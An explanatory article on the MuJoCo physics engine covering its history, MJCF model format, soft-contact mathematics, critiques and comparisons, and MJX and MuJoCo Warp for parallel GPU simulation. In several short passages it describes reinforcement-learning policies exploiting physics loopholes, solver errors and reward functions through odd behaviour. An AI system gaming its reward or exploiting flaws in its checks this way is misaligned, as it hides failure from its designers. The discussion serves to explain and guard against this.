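# MuJoCo: the physics engine, its contact model, and reward hacking in its locomotion tasks

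## What MuJoCo is and how it became a standard simulator

MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact) is a free, open-source physics engine, which is software that computes how simulated bodies move under forces in small time steps. It is especially suited to jointed bodies, such as robots, animals and people, that touch the floor, other objects or themselves. Emo Todorov's laboratory at the University of Washington began writing it in 2009. The company Roboti LLC later sold licences for it, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, bought it in October 2021 and published the source code in May 2022. Machine-learning researchers know it best for training simulated robots to walk and run.

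### One simulated leg

One example is a single hopping leg with a torso, thigh, shin and foot, and motorized hinges at the hip, knee and ankle. For simplicity, it moves only in a vertical plane, so it can fall forwards or backwards but not sideways.

An engine can describe this leg in two ways. The first is to treat every part as a free object. A free rigid body can move in six ways (sliding in three directions and turning about three axes), so four parts need 24 numbers. Most combinations of those numbers describe a leg whose parts are disconnected, so the engine has to add equations that hold them together. Each of the three hinges rules out five of the six relative motions, which makes 15, and keeping the torso in a vertical plane rules out three more. That leaves 24 − 15 − 3 = 6 independent ways for the leg to move.

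The engine can instead store just those six numbers: the torso's horizontal position, height and tilt, and the angles of the hip, knee and ankle. These are generalized coordinates, which describe a jointed body by its joint angles and positions. The leg cannot separate at the knee, because no values of the six numbers describe a separated joint.

Time advances in jumps. The timestep is the interval of simulated time that one update covers, and with a timestep of 0.002 seconds the engine makes 500 updates for each simulated second. In every update it works out the acceleration $a$ of each coordinate and uses it to move the velocities $v$ and positions $q$ forward. One of the schemes MuJoCo offers is, in its simplest form and with timestep $h$,

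$$v_{t+h} = v_t + h\,a_t, \qquad q_{t+h} = q_t + h\,v_{t+h}.$$

If the knee is turning at 1 radian per second and accelerating at 50 radians per second squared, then after one update it turns at 1.1 radians per second and its angle has grown by 0.0022 radians. Longer timesteps require less computation but are less accurate, and past some point the simulation of the leg may become unstable.

A policy is a rule that chooses the motor torques based on what the leg's sensors report, such as joint angles and velocities. This is called continuous control because a torque can take any value in a range, unlike a choice among a few buttons. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. At first the torques are more or less random, and the leg falls over. A reward function scores each step of the leg's behaviour, perhaps by forward speed, and over a great many steps the learning algorithm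 adjusts the policy to make torques that led to high scores more likely. The algorithm receives only the score, so any motion that raises the total counts as progress, whether or not it is hopping.

### An engine for optimizers

Todorov writes in *MuJoCo*, the manual for the engine's early versions, that the laboratory wrote its own simulator because existing tools were inadequate for its research. That research included optimal control (computing the best commands for a given goal) and system identification (fitting a model's masses, friction and other properties to measured motion). Such work puts the simulator in the inner loop of an optimizer, a program that repeatedly proposes a solution, simulates it, scores it and adjusts it.

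That makes speed essential. Suppose an optimizer is improving one second of the leg's motion and has to calculate how each update responds to small changes. The leg has six positions, six velocities and three motor commands. Changing each of these 15 values in turn and comparing the results with the unchanged case takes 16 evaluations per timestep, or 8,000 for the whole second. A simulator that only ran in real time would take 16 seconds for one round of improvement, and an optimizer may need hundreds of rounds. For MuJoCo 2.0, Todorov reported 300,000 evaluations per second on a three-dimensional humanoid, using all the cores of one desktop processor.

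The other requirement is physics without exploitable errors, since, in Todorov's words, "optimizers automatically search for loopholes in the physics". *Opening up a physics simulator for robotics* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2021), which announced DeepMind's purchase of the engine, makes the same point about simulators that began in games and film. Some of these ignore gyroscopic forces or overwrite velocities directly to keep a scene stable. Players will hardly notice these deviations from real physics. An optimizing agent, however, can quickly discover and exploit them, an observation the announcement credits to the artist and researcher Karl Sims.

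Before MuJoCo, physics engines for robotics and biomechanics used generalized coordinates, but they either left out contact or modelled it with springs and dampers, which requires very small timesteps, according to MuJoCo's *Overview*. Game engines such as Bullet, ODE, PhysX and Havok found contact forces by solving an optimization problem at every timestep. But they represented the position and orientation of each rigid part separately and enforced the joints numerically as constraints, which made simulations of elaborate bodies inaccurate or unstable. MuJoCo combined generalized coordinates and optimization-based contact in one general-purpose engine.

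This contrast is now partly historical, since other simulators have adopted the same combination. MuJoCo's own developers drew the contrast, and they also claimed that MuJoCo is faster and more accurate than the game engines. That claim was always about jointed bodies. For scenes with many loose objects, Todorov reported only similar speed, and for particles he expected the rival engine Flex to do better.

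### From a text file to a moving leg

A user describes a body in MJCF, MuJoCo's XML format for bodies, joints, motors, sensors and contacts. The hopping leg fits in a few lines:

```xml
<mujoco>
  <option timestep="0.002"/>
  <default> <geom type="capsule" size="0.05"/> </default>
  <worldbody>
    <geom type="plane" size="10 1 0.1"/>
    <body name="torso" pos="0 0 1.25">
      <joint type="slide" axis="1 0 0"/>
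      <joint type="slide" axis="0 0 1"/>
      <joint type="hinge" axis="0 1 0"/>
      <geom fromto="0 0 0.2  0 0 -0.2"/>
      <body name="thigh" pos="0 0 -0.2">
        <joint name="hip" axis="0 1 0"/>
        <geom fromto="0 0 0  0 0 -0.45"/>
        <body name="shin" pos="0 0 -0.45">
          <joint name="knee" axis="0 1 0"/>
          <geom fromto="0 0 0  0 0 -0.5"/>
          <body name="foot" pos="0 0 -0.5">
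            <joint name="ankle" axis="0 1 0"/>
            <geom fromto="-0.13 0 0  0.26 0 0"/>
          </body>
        </body>
      </body>
    </body>
  </worldbody>
  <actuator>
    <motor joint="hip"/> <motor joint="knee"/> <motor joint="ankle"/>
  </actuator>
</mujoco>
```

The nesting of bodies follows the anatomy, with the foot inside the shin and the shin inside the thigh. MuJoCo's *Modeling* guide explains that in MJCF this nesting already connects a body to its parent, and a joint lets the body move relative to that parent. A body without a joint is welded to its parent. The torso has two slide joints and one hinge, which together let it travel and tilt in a plane. Much of what the file leaves out, such as gravity and friction, takes a default value, and the engine calculates each part's mass from its shape.

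A built-in compiler turns this file into a data structure named mjModel, which holds everything that stays constant, such as limb lengths, masses and joint axes. A second structure, mjData, holds everything that changes, including the state. *MuJoCo Basics*, a guide from the MuJoCo-based robotics library mink, lists the state as the time, the generalized positions and the generalized velocities. The rest of mjData is working space for intermediate results. A program can therefore use one mjModel with a thousand mjData structures, each with the leg in a different pose, and run them on separate processor threads.

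One call of the function mj_step advances the state by one timestep. MuJoCo's documentation divides the call into two parts: the engine computes the accelerations at the present moment, then integrates them over the timestep. For the leg, the work goes roughly in this order:

1. From the six coordinates, the engine works out where each part is in space and how the leg's mass resists acceleration.
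2. It looks for shapes that touch or overlap, such as the foot and the floor.
3. It adds up gravity, the effects of the leg's present motion, any springs and damping in the joints, and the motor torques.
4. It finds the contact forces, and with them the acceleration of every coordinate.
5. It updates the velocities and positions, and moves the clock forward by 0.002 seconds.

Finding the contact forces is the difficult part, and the one where MuJoCo's designers made their most distinctive choices.

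Researchers also use MuJoCo in biology. It can route a tendon around a bone, and its muscle model computes force from the muscle's activation, length and speed, so researchers can drive a simulated human leg by its muscles. Neuroscientists at the Janelia Research Campus and Google DeepMind have used the engine to simulate a whole fruit fly walking and flying.

### From paid licence to open source

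Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa described the engine in a 2012 conference paper subtitled *A physics engine for model-based control*. In model-based control, the controller uses the simulator itself to predict and plan. Much of the reinforcement learning that later made MuJoCo famous instead treats the engine as a black box that takes torques and returns motion. This differs from the use its designers had in mind, but the two are related, and both need a fast simulator with physics that a controller can't exploit.

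Under Roboti, MuJoCo was a commercial product. A licence cost hundreds or even thousands of dollars a year, depending on its type, according to Freethink's *DeepMind’s pricey robot simulator is now available for free*. The sample program in Todorov's manual begins by loading a licence key from a file, a step that is gone from the same program in the current documentation. Companies could easily afford the fee, but it was an obstacle for students, and anyone who wanted to rerun a published MuJoCo experiment had to pay it too. TechTalks expected free access to help scientists struggling with the costs of robotics research.

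DeepMind announced its purchase of MuJoCo on 18 October 2021. MuJoCo was already its robotics team's preferred simulator, and Tassa and Erez, who co-wrote the 2012 paper, signed the announcement. The company made the compiled library free immediately and promised to release the source code under a permissive licence, then maintain the engine as a community project. The Robot Report noted that holders of paid licences would keep their support. In the long term, Tassa and colleagues also wanted to make MJCF an open standard.

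Seven months later, on 23 May 2022, Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool (2022) reported in *Open-sourcing MuJoCo* that the entire codebase was on GitHub. The licence is Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. Their near-term plans included multi-threaded simulation of many copies at once, easier assembly of models from parts, and built-in derivatives of the physics.

DeepMind has kept the main promises. Users can now build and edit models in code, whereas Todorov's manual limited them to XML files. MuJoCo's *Changelog* lists six releases between mid-April and late July 2026 and credits outside contributors by their GitHub names. It also lists an option to split a single step across several processor threads. Version 3.14.0 followed on 22 September 2026, and by 11 November the latest release was Google DeepMind's *mujoco 4.0.1* (2026). Two other versions, MJX and MuJoCo Warp,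 run the simulation on graphics processors. The plan for MJCF has made less progress, or at least less formal progress, but other programs, including the physics engine Newton, read the format.

Some of MuJoCo's frequent releases change the physics, which matters to anyone comparing results. Version 3.7.0, released in April 2026, introduced a new way to integrate the rotation of free-floating bodies. This method let bodies gain energy during contact and in fluids, which is the kind of loophole Todorov wrote about. The developers therefore restricted it less than a month later, and they replaced it in July.

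### A handful of bodies as the common test

In 2016, OpenAI released Gym, a collection of reinforcement learning tasks that share one interface. The learning program sends an action, and the task returns a new observation and a reward. Some of the tasks used bodies simulated in MuJoCo, and five of these tasks became standard in the field.

| Body | Build | Moves in | Motors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
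| Hopper | one leg | a vertical plane | 3 |
| HalfCheetah | a trunk with a front and a back leg | a vertical plane | 6 |
| Walker2d | two legs side by side | a vertical plane | 6 |
| Ant | four legs around a round torso | three dimensions | 8 |
| Humanoid | torso, two arms, two legs | three dimensions | 17 |

The hopping leg in the MJCF file above is a simplified Hopper. All five tasks reward forward movement, but Humanoid also gives a fixed bonus for every step on which the body stays upright, and at ordinary speeds that bonus makes up most of the reward.

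Before such collections, a laboratory could test a new learning algorithm on its own robot model, which made it hard to tell whether a good result came from the algorithm or from a robot that was easy to control. With Gym, researchers could use the same bodies and rewards and compare their learning curves with those in earlier papers. The bodies also span a useful range of difficulty, from three motors to 17, and simulate quickly on ordinary computers.

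DeepMind published its own collection of tasks, the DeepMind Control Suite, in January 2018, with Tassa and Erez again among the authors. It has its own versions of the cheetah, hopper, walker and humanoid, as well as simpler systems such as a pole balanced on a cart. Unlike Gym, it puts the rewards of its tasks on a common scale. Researchers could now report results on two collections, but both ran on MuJoCo and used largely similar simulated bodies.

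The tasks have also changed, as described in *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* by the Farama Foundation, which maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium. A second version soon followed the first to fix configuration errors. A version built on a newer MuJoCo interface came out in 2018, followed by one that let users alter the reward function and, slightly, the robot. The tasks have since reached version 5. A score on "Hopper" is therefore hard to interpret without the version number.

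It is difficult to measure how widely researchers use MuJoCo today. The 2012 paper had 5,329 citations on Google Scholar by April 2024, but that count misses people who use the engine without citing it and includes papers that only mention it. More recent work also suggests wide use. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* documents a Newton solver built on MuJoCo. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a Google AI model that learns to operate a pedal bin with Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. The model first builds a copy of the bin in MuJoCo to practise on.

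## How MuJoCo computes contact forces, and how close they are to reality

The hopping leg moves according to one equation:

$$M\dot v + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

Here $v$ contains the velocities of the leg's six generalized coordinates and $\dot v$ their accelerations. The matrix $M$ describes how the leg's mass resists acceleration, $c$ combines gravity and the effects of the leg's current motion, $\tau$ contains the motor torques and any springs and damping in the joints, and $f$ contains the contact forces. The matrix $J$ converts the six velocities into the velocity of each contact point, and its transpose $J^T$ converts a force at a contact point into its effect on the six coordinates.

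At the start of a timestep the engine can calculate everything in this equation except $f$ and $\dot v$, which depend on each other. The floor's push on the foot depends on how the foot would accelerate without it, and the push then changes that acceleration. If the heel and the toe both touch the floor, a push at the heel also changes the toe's acceleration, so the engine has to find all the contact forces together.

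### Hard contact and springs

One approach treats bodies as perfectly rigid. In this hard contact model, bodies never overlap, a contact can push but not pull, and there is either a gap or a force, never both:

$$\text{gap} \ge 0, \qquad \text{force} \ge 0, \qquad \text{gap}\times\text{force} = 0$$

The last condition is called complementarity. Friction must also obey Coulomb's law, which limits the sideways force to the friction coefficient $\mu$ times the force pressing the surfaces together. When a body slides, friction must point opposite to the direction of sliding.

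These rules are short but hard to compute with. While the gap is zero, the force can take any value, so it can't be calculated from the gap alone. For example, the weight of a rigid table can be split among its four legs in infinitely many ways, all of which leave the table standing still. With friction, the problem is also NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly. MuJoCo's developers raise this objection in the *Computation* chapter of the documentation, but they admit that it concerns the worst cases and that many practical ones may be easy.

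The other approach puts an imaginary spring and damper at each contact. The force is a stiffness times the overlap, plus a damping coefficient times the speed of approach, so it can be computed directly. But this formula doesn't include the other forces acting on the body. If the hip motor suddenly drives the foot downwards, the spring force increases only after the foot has sunk further. The simulation therefore corrects each error only after it has occurred, and it easily becomes unstable when the springs are stiff.

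Beker, Geist and Martius (2026) note in *LODOS* that mechanical engineering software still relies on spring-damper contact, with timesteps that shrink when the motion requires it, and that engineers have checked such models thoroughly against measurements. However, variable timesteps work poorly for running thousands of simulations in parallel, because the whole batch has to wait for the slowest one.

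### From Gauss's principle to soft contact

MuJoCo's model starts from a principle that Carl Friedrich Gauss published in 1829. A constrained system accelerates in the way that differs least from its free acceleration, with the differences weighted by mass. In symbols, if $a_0 = M^{-1}(\tau - c)$ is the acceleration without contact and the constraint demands an acceleration $a_{\text{ref}}$ at the contact point, then

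$$\dot v = \arg\min_x\; (x-a_0)^T M\,(x-a_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Jx = a_{\text{ref}}.$$

A ball resting on a rigid floor would fall with acceleration $-g$ if the floor were absent. With the floor there, the ball's acceleration can only be zero or upward, and the allowed value closest to $-g$ is zero. To make up the difference, the floor exerts an upward force equal in magnitude to the ball's weight.

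MuJoCo softens the principle by turning the demand into a cost. For a ball of mass $m$ pressing on the floor, with vertical acceleration $x$, the engine minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,m\,(x+g)^2 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2R}\,(x-a_{\text{ref}})^2 .$$

The first term grows as the ball's acceleration departs from free fall, and the second as it departs from the contact's target acceleration. The softening term $R$ sets the balance between them. The contact becomes hard as $R$ approaches zero and weakens toward having no effect as $R$ grows. MuJoCo requires $R$ to be positive.

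The target $a_{\text{ref}}$, called the reference acceleration, is where the spring and damper return:

$$a_{\text{ref}} = -b\cdot(\text{velocity}) - k\cdot(\text{overlap})$$

Velocity and overlap are both positive into the floor, so the reference acceleration of an overlapping body at rest points up, out of the floor. This acceleration is an input to the minimization, not the contact force itself. The minimization also accounts for gravity, the motors and every other contact, so it avoids the spring-damper model's delay.

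Users don't set $R$ directly. They choose the impedance $d$, a number between 0 and 1 that says how strongly the engine enforces the constraint, and the engine computes

$$R = \frac{1-d}{d}\,\hat A,$$

where $\hat A$ estimates how readily the contact point accelerates when something pushes it. For the ball, $\hat A = 1/m$. Putting this $R$ into the minimization gives

$$x = d\,a_{\text{ref}} + (1-d)(-g),$$

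so the ball's acceleration is a weighted average of what the contact asks for and free fall.

Friction limits the contact forces that the engine can choose. Drawn as arrows from the contact point, the forces that Coulomb's law allows fill a cone around the direction perpendicular to the surface, and a rougher surface has a wider cone. By default, MuJoCo replaces the round cone with a four-sided pyramid, which can be faster to compute. The developers recommend trying the round cone because it is closer to reality. *Contact Models in Robotics* (Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a different contact model with a four-sided pyramid, a cube sent sliding in a straight line drifted sideways because the pyramid biases friction towards its corners.

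For all contacts at once, the problem becomes

$$f = \arg\min_{\lambda}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^T(A+R)\lambda + \lambda^T(a_u - a_{\text{ref}}), \qquad A = JM^{-1}J^T,$$

where $\lambda$ runs over all combinations of forces inside the friction cones and $a_u$ is the acceleration that the contact points would have without contact. The problem is convex, which means that the cost has the shape of a bowl. Because $R$ is positive, the bowl has exactly one lowest point. Even the four-legged table gets a single answer, because large forces cost more and the engine therefore shares out the load.

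The convex problem drops complementarity, so two surfaces can push on each other while they are moving apart. Most criticism of MuJoCo's contact model concerns this or the softness of the contacts.

### A ball at rest

Suppose the ball's contact has a constant impedance of $d = 0.95$, a time constant of $T = 0.02$ seconds and a damping ratio of $\zeta = 1$. The time constant sets how quickly the contact tries to undo an overlap, and a damping ratio of 1 is the lowest at which it does so without bouncing. For constant impedance, the conversion formulas in MuJoCo's *Modeling* guide reduce to

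$$b = \frac{2}{d\,T}, \qquad k = \frac{d}{d^2\,T^2\zeta^2} = \frac{1}{d\,T^2\zeta^2} \approx 2{,}630\ \text{s}^{-2}.$$

When the ball has just touched the floor, with no speed and no overlap, the reference acceleration is zero. The floor then carries only 95% of the ball's weight, and the ball accelerates downwards at the missing 5% of $g$. As it sinks by a depth $\delta$, the spring term adds an upward acceleration of $d\,k\,\delta = \delta/(T^2\zeta^2)$. The ball comes to rest where the two cancel:

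$$\delta = (1-d)\,g\,T^2\zeta^2 = 0.05 \times 9.81 \times 0.0004 \approx 0.0002\ \text{m}$$

The ball sinks 0.2 mm, and halving the time constant to 0.01 seconds reduces this to a quarter, about 0.05 mm. With MuJoCo's default impedance, which rises from 0.9 to 0.95 over the first millimetre of overlap, the ball sinks slightly less than 0.4 mm.

Mass cancels out of the formula, so a bowling ball and a table tennis ball sink equally far. This happens because a heavier body gets a smaller $R$, which makes its contact stiffer. This is convenient because one setting works for bodies of very different sizes, but a real floor gives way more under a heavier ball.

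Overlap is much deeper in an impact than at rest. Under the same equations, a ball arriving at speed $u$ sinks by about $uT/e$ before it stops, where $e \approx 2.718$. At 1 metre per second that is 7 mm, almost 40 times the resting depth, and halving the time constant only halves it. Unless the user turns off a safety setting, MuJoCo also keeps the time constant at no less than two timesteps, or 0.004 seconds for the hopping leg, because a stiffer contact could make the simulation unstable. Harder contacts therefore generally need shorter timesteps and more computation.

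### Solving the problem, forwards and backwards

MuJoCo has three algorithms for finding the lowest point of the cost function. Newton's method, the default, uses the function's curvature as well as its slope. It usually needs about five iterations and rarely more than 20. The conjugate gradient method needs more iterations, but each takes less computation. The developers suggest it for large models where many contacts slip and Newton's method slows down. Projected Gauss-Seidel, the former default, adjusts one force component at a time and quickly reaches a rough answer. All three can start from the previous timestep's forces, which saves much of the computation when contacts persist. Since the function has only one lowest point, the choice of algorithm affects speed and precision but not which answer is correct.

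Convexity also lets MuJoCo compute inverse dynamics. Normally the engine computes motion from torques. In inverse dynamics, it starts with the positions, velocities and accelerations and computes the forces that produced them. The slope of a smooth convex function is zero at its minimum, and the engine can also solve this equation for the torques. The matrix $A$, which couples the contacts to each other, drops out. Only the diagonal term $R$ remains, so the engine can calculate the forces at each contact separately, using a formula.

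For the resting ball, an overlap of 0.2 mm implies a reference acceleration of 0.52 metres per second squared. The ball's actual acceleration is zero, so the contact force is $0.52/R$. With $1/R = 19m$, that is $9.81m$, the ball's weight. If the contact were hard, the force could not be computed from the motion, just as a person pushing against a rigid wall stands equally still whether pushing gently or with full strength. An optimizer can use inverse dynamics to compute the torques that a whole proposed motion would require, and the engine can use it to check its own forward calculation.

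An integrator then uses the acceleration to update the system's velocity and position. The recommended integrator, implicitfast, accounts for how damping forces will change during the timestep. It takes about as much computation as the simple scheme in the previous section and is more stable. A fourth-order Runge-Kutta integrator, which computes the forces four times per timestep, is better for systems that should conserve energy, such as a frictionless pendulum.

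### Slipping, lifting and softness

Bodies that should stick in place creep slowly in MuJoCo. With the round cone, sideways motion creates no overlap, so the reference acceleration for friction has damping but no spring. The damping has to supply part of the force that holds a block on a slope, and it can do that only if the block is moving. With the settings from the ball example, the formulas give a creep of roughly a millimetre per second on a 10-degree slope. Castro, Permenter and Han (2021) call this slip noticeable in *An Unconstrained Convex Formulation of Compliant Contact*, a paper on the rival simulator Drake. The slip hardly matters for a running leg whose foot touches the ground for a fraction of a second, but a simulated hand that has to hold a cup for a minute might drop it.

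To reduce slipping, MuJoCo's developers advise users to switch to the round cone, strengthen friction relative to the perpendicular force and solve the problem very precisely. If that isn't enough, users can add a no-slip pass, which recalculates only the friction forces, with $R = 0$, after the main solver has finished. This usually works, but the final forces no longer solve a single well-defined problem, and the developers report occasional instability in models where many contacts interact.

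Sliding causes a different error. Carpentier, Le Lidec and Montaut (2024), in *From Compliant to Rigid Contact Simulation*, object that MuJoCo's relaxed problem gives "distant and compliant interactions". In the rigid version of the convex model, a sliding body glides above the surface at a height of timestep × friction coefficient × speed. With a timestep of 0.002 seconds, a friction coefficient of 0.5 and a speed of 1 metre per second, the gap is 1 mm. Castro and colleagues, whose simulator uses a similar convex model, show that softer contact reduces the gap, but that some of it remains in a damped soft contact however short the timestep. They accept this error because feet and fingers mostly stick and usually slide slowly when they slide. MuJoCo also limits the distance at which these forces act, because a contact starts to push only when the surfaces come within a margin that the user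 can set.

The developers reply more broadly that hard contact is itself an approximation. Real materials deform, and an object that has sunk into a soft surface should rise a little when something pushes it sideways. Le Lidec and colleagues agree that the rules of hard contact are open to debate, though they consider them well tested and better than the relaxations. The developers' argument justifies some lift, but it is less convincing as a defence of lift that depends on numerical settings rather than on the material.

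Le Lidec and colleagues argue that MuJoCo's choice of $R$, which sets how soft a contact is, has no physical justification and mainly makes the problem easier to solve, whereas Drake derives its value from the stiffness of the materials. The example of the ball, which sinks equally far whatever its mass, supports their argument. MuJoCo also assumes that every material recovers its shape before the next contact, so a simulated finger that presses twice in quick succession into slow-recovering foam meets the same resistance both times.

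The softness of the contacts depends on the settings. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) simulated throws of a 10 cm cube in MuJoCo at three stiffnesses. With $k = 2{,}500$, close to the default, the cube's maximum depth in the ground averaged 12 mm over the throws. The impact formula gives the same depth for a speed of about 1.6 metres per second. At the softest setting, $k = 100$, the cube sank 40 mm. The deformation of a real cube is often too small to see.

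Parmar and colleagues then trained neural networks to predict the cube's motion, and the networks did much worse on the stiffer cubes. The researchers acknowledge that MuJoCo can be realistic if users tune the stiffness. But common benchmarks often keep the default values, so a learning method may look good on them partly because their contacts are softer than those of real robots.

In September 2026 the developers added an integrator called discrete, which addresses much of this problem. It solves for the contact forces and new velocities together, evaluating each contact's spring and damper at the end of the timestep instead of the beginning. This keeps contacts stable at any stiffness and timestep. With the safety setting off, a very short time constant brings a contact close to the rigid limit, where the engine removes an overlap within one timestep.

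The integrator's drawback is extra damping, which grows as the timestep gets longer relative to the time constant. The integrator is new and subject to change, and because it is optional, models that use the older integrators behave as before. It does not restore complementarity, because the solver still minimizes the same kind of convex objective.

### What the comparisons measured

The best-known comparison that includes MuJoCo is *Simulation tools for model-based robotics* (2015), which tested it against Bullet, Havok, ODE and PhysX. The test was not independent, because Erez, Tassa and Todorov wrote both this paper and the 2012 paper on MuJoCo. It also evaluated each engine as a whole, including collision detection and the treatment of joints, so it is hard to attribute a difference to the contact model.

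Le Lidec and colleagues avoided that difficulty by re-implementing several contact models in one program with shared code for everything else, so their results concern the type of model MuJoCo uses, not MuJoCo itself. In one test, they dragged a 1 kg cube across a plane with a force that grew from 0 to 20 newtons over one second. Under the convex model, the cube slid above the plane at a height proportional to the timestep, and the error in its path was also proportional to the timestep.

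They also tested a simulated four-legged robot, Solo-12, with a controller that plans ahead using a model of the robot. On flat ground with good grip ($\mu = 0.9$), the choice of contact model hardly changed the robot's speed. On slippery ground ($\mu = 0.3$) with bumps of about 10 cm, speeds under the convex model differed clearly from those under the full hard-contact model. This fits the theory, since the convex model's characteristic error occurs when feet slide.

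The hard-contact solver, a form of Gauss-Seidel, sometimes ran out of iterations on the bumpy ground, and it failed when a 1,000 kg cube rested on a 1-gram cube. Newton's method, applied to the convex problem, handled the cubes well. Le Lidec and colleagues concluded that no existing method was fully satisfactory, and that a somewhat inaccurate simulation can still be useful, unlike one that fails.

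Solving the hard-contact rules more accurately does not necessarily make a simulation more realistic. Testing realism requires comparing the simulation with measured motion. Carpentier and colleagues cite experiments that compared the contact models of current simulators, not only MuJoCo's, with real-world data and found that they still failed to capture contact accurately.

In 2026 the developers of new engines were using MuJoCo Warp as their reference. In *ComFree-Sim*, Borse, Xie and colleagues (2026) replaced MuJoCo Warp's contact solver with a direct formula but kept its collision detection and integration, so any difference had to come from the contact calculation. In one test, they dropped five 5-by-5 arrays of cubes, cylinders, spheres and other simple shapes, each about 5 cm across, and measured how far they overlapped. From this and further tests of friction and stability, they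 report physical fidelity comparable to MuJoCo Warp's. Beker and colleagues make a similar claim for their own engine, Lodos, in which a small robot duck could get up and roll using a policy trained in MuJoCo Warp, with no further training. These results show that quite different contact calculations can agree with MuJoCo's, but such comparisons would not reveal an error that the engines share.

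## How MJX and MuJoCo Warp run thousands of simulations at once

Training a walking policy takes more experience than one simulated robot can easily supply. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025) trained walking policies for 200 million steps on flat ground and then 100 million on rough ground. At 50 motor commands per second, the flat-ground training alone equals 46 days of walking. *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for humanoid robots, ran one simulation on one processor core at 7 to 11 times real time. At that speed, 46 days of walking would take four to seven days to simulate.

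Running many simulations side by side shortens this, even if each one becomes slower, because it raises throughput, the total number of steps per second across all simulations. In an invented example, a processor core needs 0.1 milliseconds per step, so one simulation makes 10,000 steps per second and takes almost three hours to make 100 million. A graphics processor might need 10 milliseconds per step, a hundred times as long, but advance 4,000 copies of the robot each time. It would then make 400,000 steps per second and reach 100 million in just over four minutes.

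Reinforcement learning can use thousands of simulations at once because they don't depend on each other. Each runs the same policy from a different starting pose, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy using all the scores together. A controller that plans while a real robot is moving instead needs a quick answer for one state.

Training in minutes also makes it easier to refine the reward, according to Zakka and colleagues. Policies often earn their reward through odd, unexpected behaviour, so the designer has to watch the result, change the reward and train again, usually several times.

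### MJX: one program for a whole batch

MJX (MuJoCo XLA) came out with MuJoCo 3 in 2023. It grew out of Brax, a physics and reinforcement learning library from another group at Google. According to Brax's announcement, the team wrote a MuJoCo-like simulation method only as a baseline for a paper and did not expect to develop it further. It ran surprisingly well on accelerators (graphics processors and Google's TPU chips), and they joined MuJoCo's developers to build a fuller version. According to The Robot Report, colleagues from Everyday Robots, Google's robotics project, also joined the combined team.

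The developers rewrote the engine in JAX, a Python library for calculations on arrays. For the hopping leg, MJX works like this:

1. MuJoCo's ordinary compiler turns the MJCF file into an mjModel, and MJX copies it to the accelerator.
2. The function mjx.step advances one leg by one timestep. It follows the same algorithms as ordinary MuJoCo but works on JAX arrays, such as an array of the leg's six positions.
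3. JAX converts this function into one that accepts a batch. For 4,096 legs, the positions become a table of 4,096 rows and six columns.
4. A compiler, XLA, translates the batched function into a program for the accelerator, for exactly these array sizes. This took one to three minutes on Playground's tasks.

In code, the last three steps are short:

```python
def one_step(leg):
    return mjx.step(mjx_model, leg)

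all_step = jax.jit(jax.vmap(one_step))
legs = all_step(legs)      # every leg is now 0.002 s older
```

The policy and the learning algorithm can run on the same chip, so the data doesn't have to travel back and forth between processors.

The fixed array sizes require a lot of extra computation when many contacts are possible. The leg has no contacts in flight and one or more after landing. Ordinary MuJoCo finds the shapes that touch and handles only those, but the compiled program can't resize its arrays, so it reserves space for every contact that could occur and runs the computation on all of them. This adds little work for the hopping leg, because only seven pairs of shapes can collide. Each of the four parts can hit the floor, and three pairs of parts can hit each other, since MuJoCo ignores collisions between a part and its parent by default. But a scene with 100 loose objects has 4,950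 pairs among the objects alone.

MuJoCo's MJX documentation compares the versions on a scene with one humanoid:

| Processor | Version | Steps per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apple M3 Max | ordinary MuJoCo | 650,000 |
| AMD 3995WX, 64 cores | ordinary MuJoCo | 1.8 million |
| NVIDIA A100 | MJX, 8,192 copies | 950,000 |
| Google TPU v5, 8 chips | MJX, 16,384 copies | 2.7 million |

A large workstation running ordinary MuJoCo thus beat one A100 at pure simulation. MJX also slowed down faster than ordinary MuJoCo as the developers added humanoids to the scene, up to ten. When simulating a single copy of a scene, MJX can be ten times slower than ordinary MuJoCo. Its advantage in training comes partly from running the learning on the same chip as the simulation, and partly because powerful graphics processors are more common than 64-core workstations.

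Users can speed up MJX by simplifying the physics. In Playground's walking tasks, only the robot's feet can collide with anything, and the hopper's solver runs for at most four iterations. According to MuJoCo's documentation, such shortcuts are acceptable because accurate contact forces matter less in reinforcement learning, where users often add noise to the physics anyway. This argument is only partly convincing, because added noise differs between simulations, while a solver that stops early may make similar errors in all of them, and a policy could learn to depend on those errors.

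The JAX version also can't simulate deformable bodies. It has only the simpler of MuJoCo's two fluid models, and its cylinders and ellipsoids collide only with other simple shapes. It lacks the no-slip pass, which stops a simulated hand from slowly losing its grip. Muscles, round friction cones and Newton's method were missing from the first version in 2023 but have since been added.

### MuJoCo Warp and Newton

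Google DeepMind and NVIDIA jointly develop MuJoCo Warp. They wrote it in Warp, NVIDIA's Python framework for programming graphics processors. Warp doesn't make the amount of computation depend on the number of possible contacts. All simulated worlds share one list of contacts, so a robot that has fallen over can use more of the list than a robot in mid-jump. The solver can also stop as soon as it has converged in every world.

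*Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026) simulated human bones and muscles with MuJoCo Warp because contact can occur all over the body and the number of active constraints keeps changing.

The user still sets a maximum length for the lists. Short lists save memory and time, but according to MuJoCo's guide to MuJoCo Warp, an overflow leads to undefined behaviour, so the motion in that world may no longer follow the intended physics. The engine records overflows and prints warnings by default. Printing the warnings can slow training badly, so users may turn them off, but then they need to check the record themselves.

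MuJoCo Warp runs fast only on NVIDIA hardware, and its developers are still trying to speed up single mechanisms with more than about 60 degrees of freedom. It also lacks the no-slip pass. The guide still recommends ordinary MuJoCo for running one simulation in real time, such as when a person steers a virtual robot.

MJX now offers both engines through one interface. MJX-JAX is the original, and MJX-Warp calls MuJoCo Warp from a JAX program. The developers recommend MJX-JAX for small scenes and for computing derivatives, and MJX-Warp for everything else. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Playground has moved to MuJoCo Warp.

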